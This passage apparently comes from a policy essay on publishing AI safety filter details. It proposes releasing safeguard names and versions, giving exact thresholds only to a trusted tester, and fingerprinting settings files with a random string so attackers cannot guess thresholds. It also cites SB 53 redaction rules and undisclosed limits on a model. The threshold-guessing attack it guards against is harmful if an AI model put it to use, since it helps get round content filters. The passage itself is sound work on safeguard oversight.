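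The vendor could publish the name, purpose and version of each safeguard and give the thresholds only to a trusted tester. Amironesei and Dunietz support a similar division in general terms, since they expect public documents to contain less than those for customers or regulators. Most buyers would lose little, because they can learn almost nothing from a threshold of 0.7 on a vendor's private scale and can see its effects in the violation and over-refusal rates. Researchers comparing filter designs would lose more and would need an agreement with the vendor or the tester to get the thresholds.

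For this to work, the public version number has to change whenever the threshold does. The vendor could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the complete settings file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. *IBIB* identifies its tool catalogues and grading code this way. The file should include a long random string so that an attacker can't find the threshold by guessing values and checking them against the fingerprint. The trusted tester, who has the file, can later confirm that its settings match the fingerprint.

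Under SB 53, developers may remove details from their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A benchmark could apply the same rule to thresholds and to results on weapons questions.

The arrangement depends on a tester that both the vendor and the public trust. AISI's reported exclusion from the pre-release tests of Mythos 5.1 suggests that vendors won't always cooperate with one. But the public part of the record would be useful even without such a tester. If Anthropic had listed every safeguard on Fable 5 at launch, benchmark operators would have known about the hidden limit on AI research from the start.
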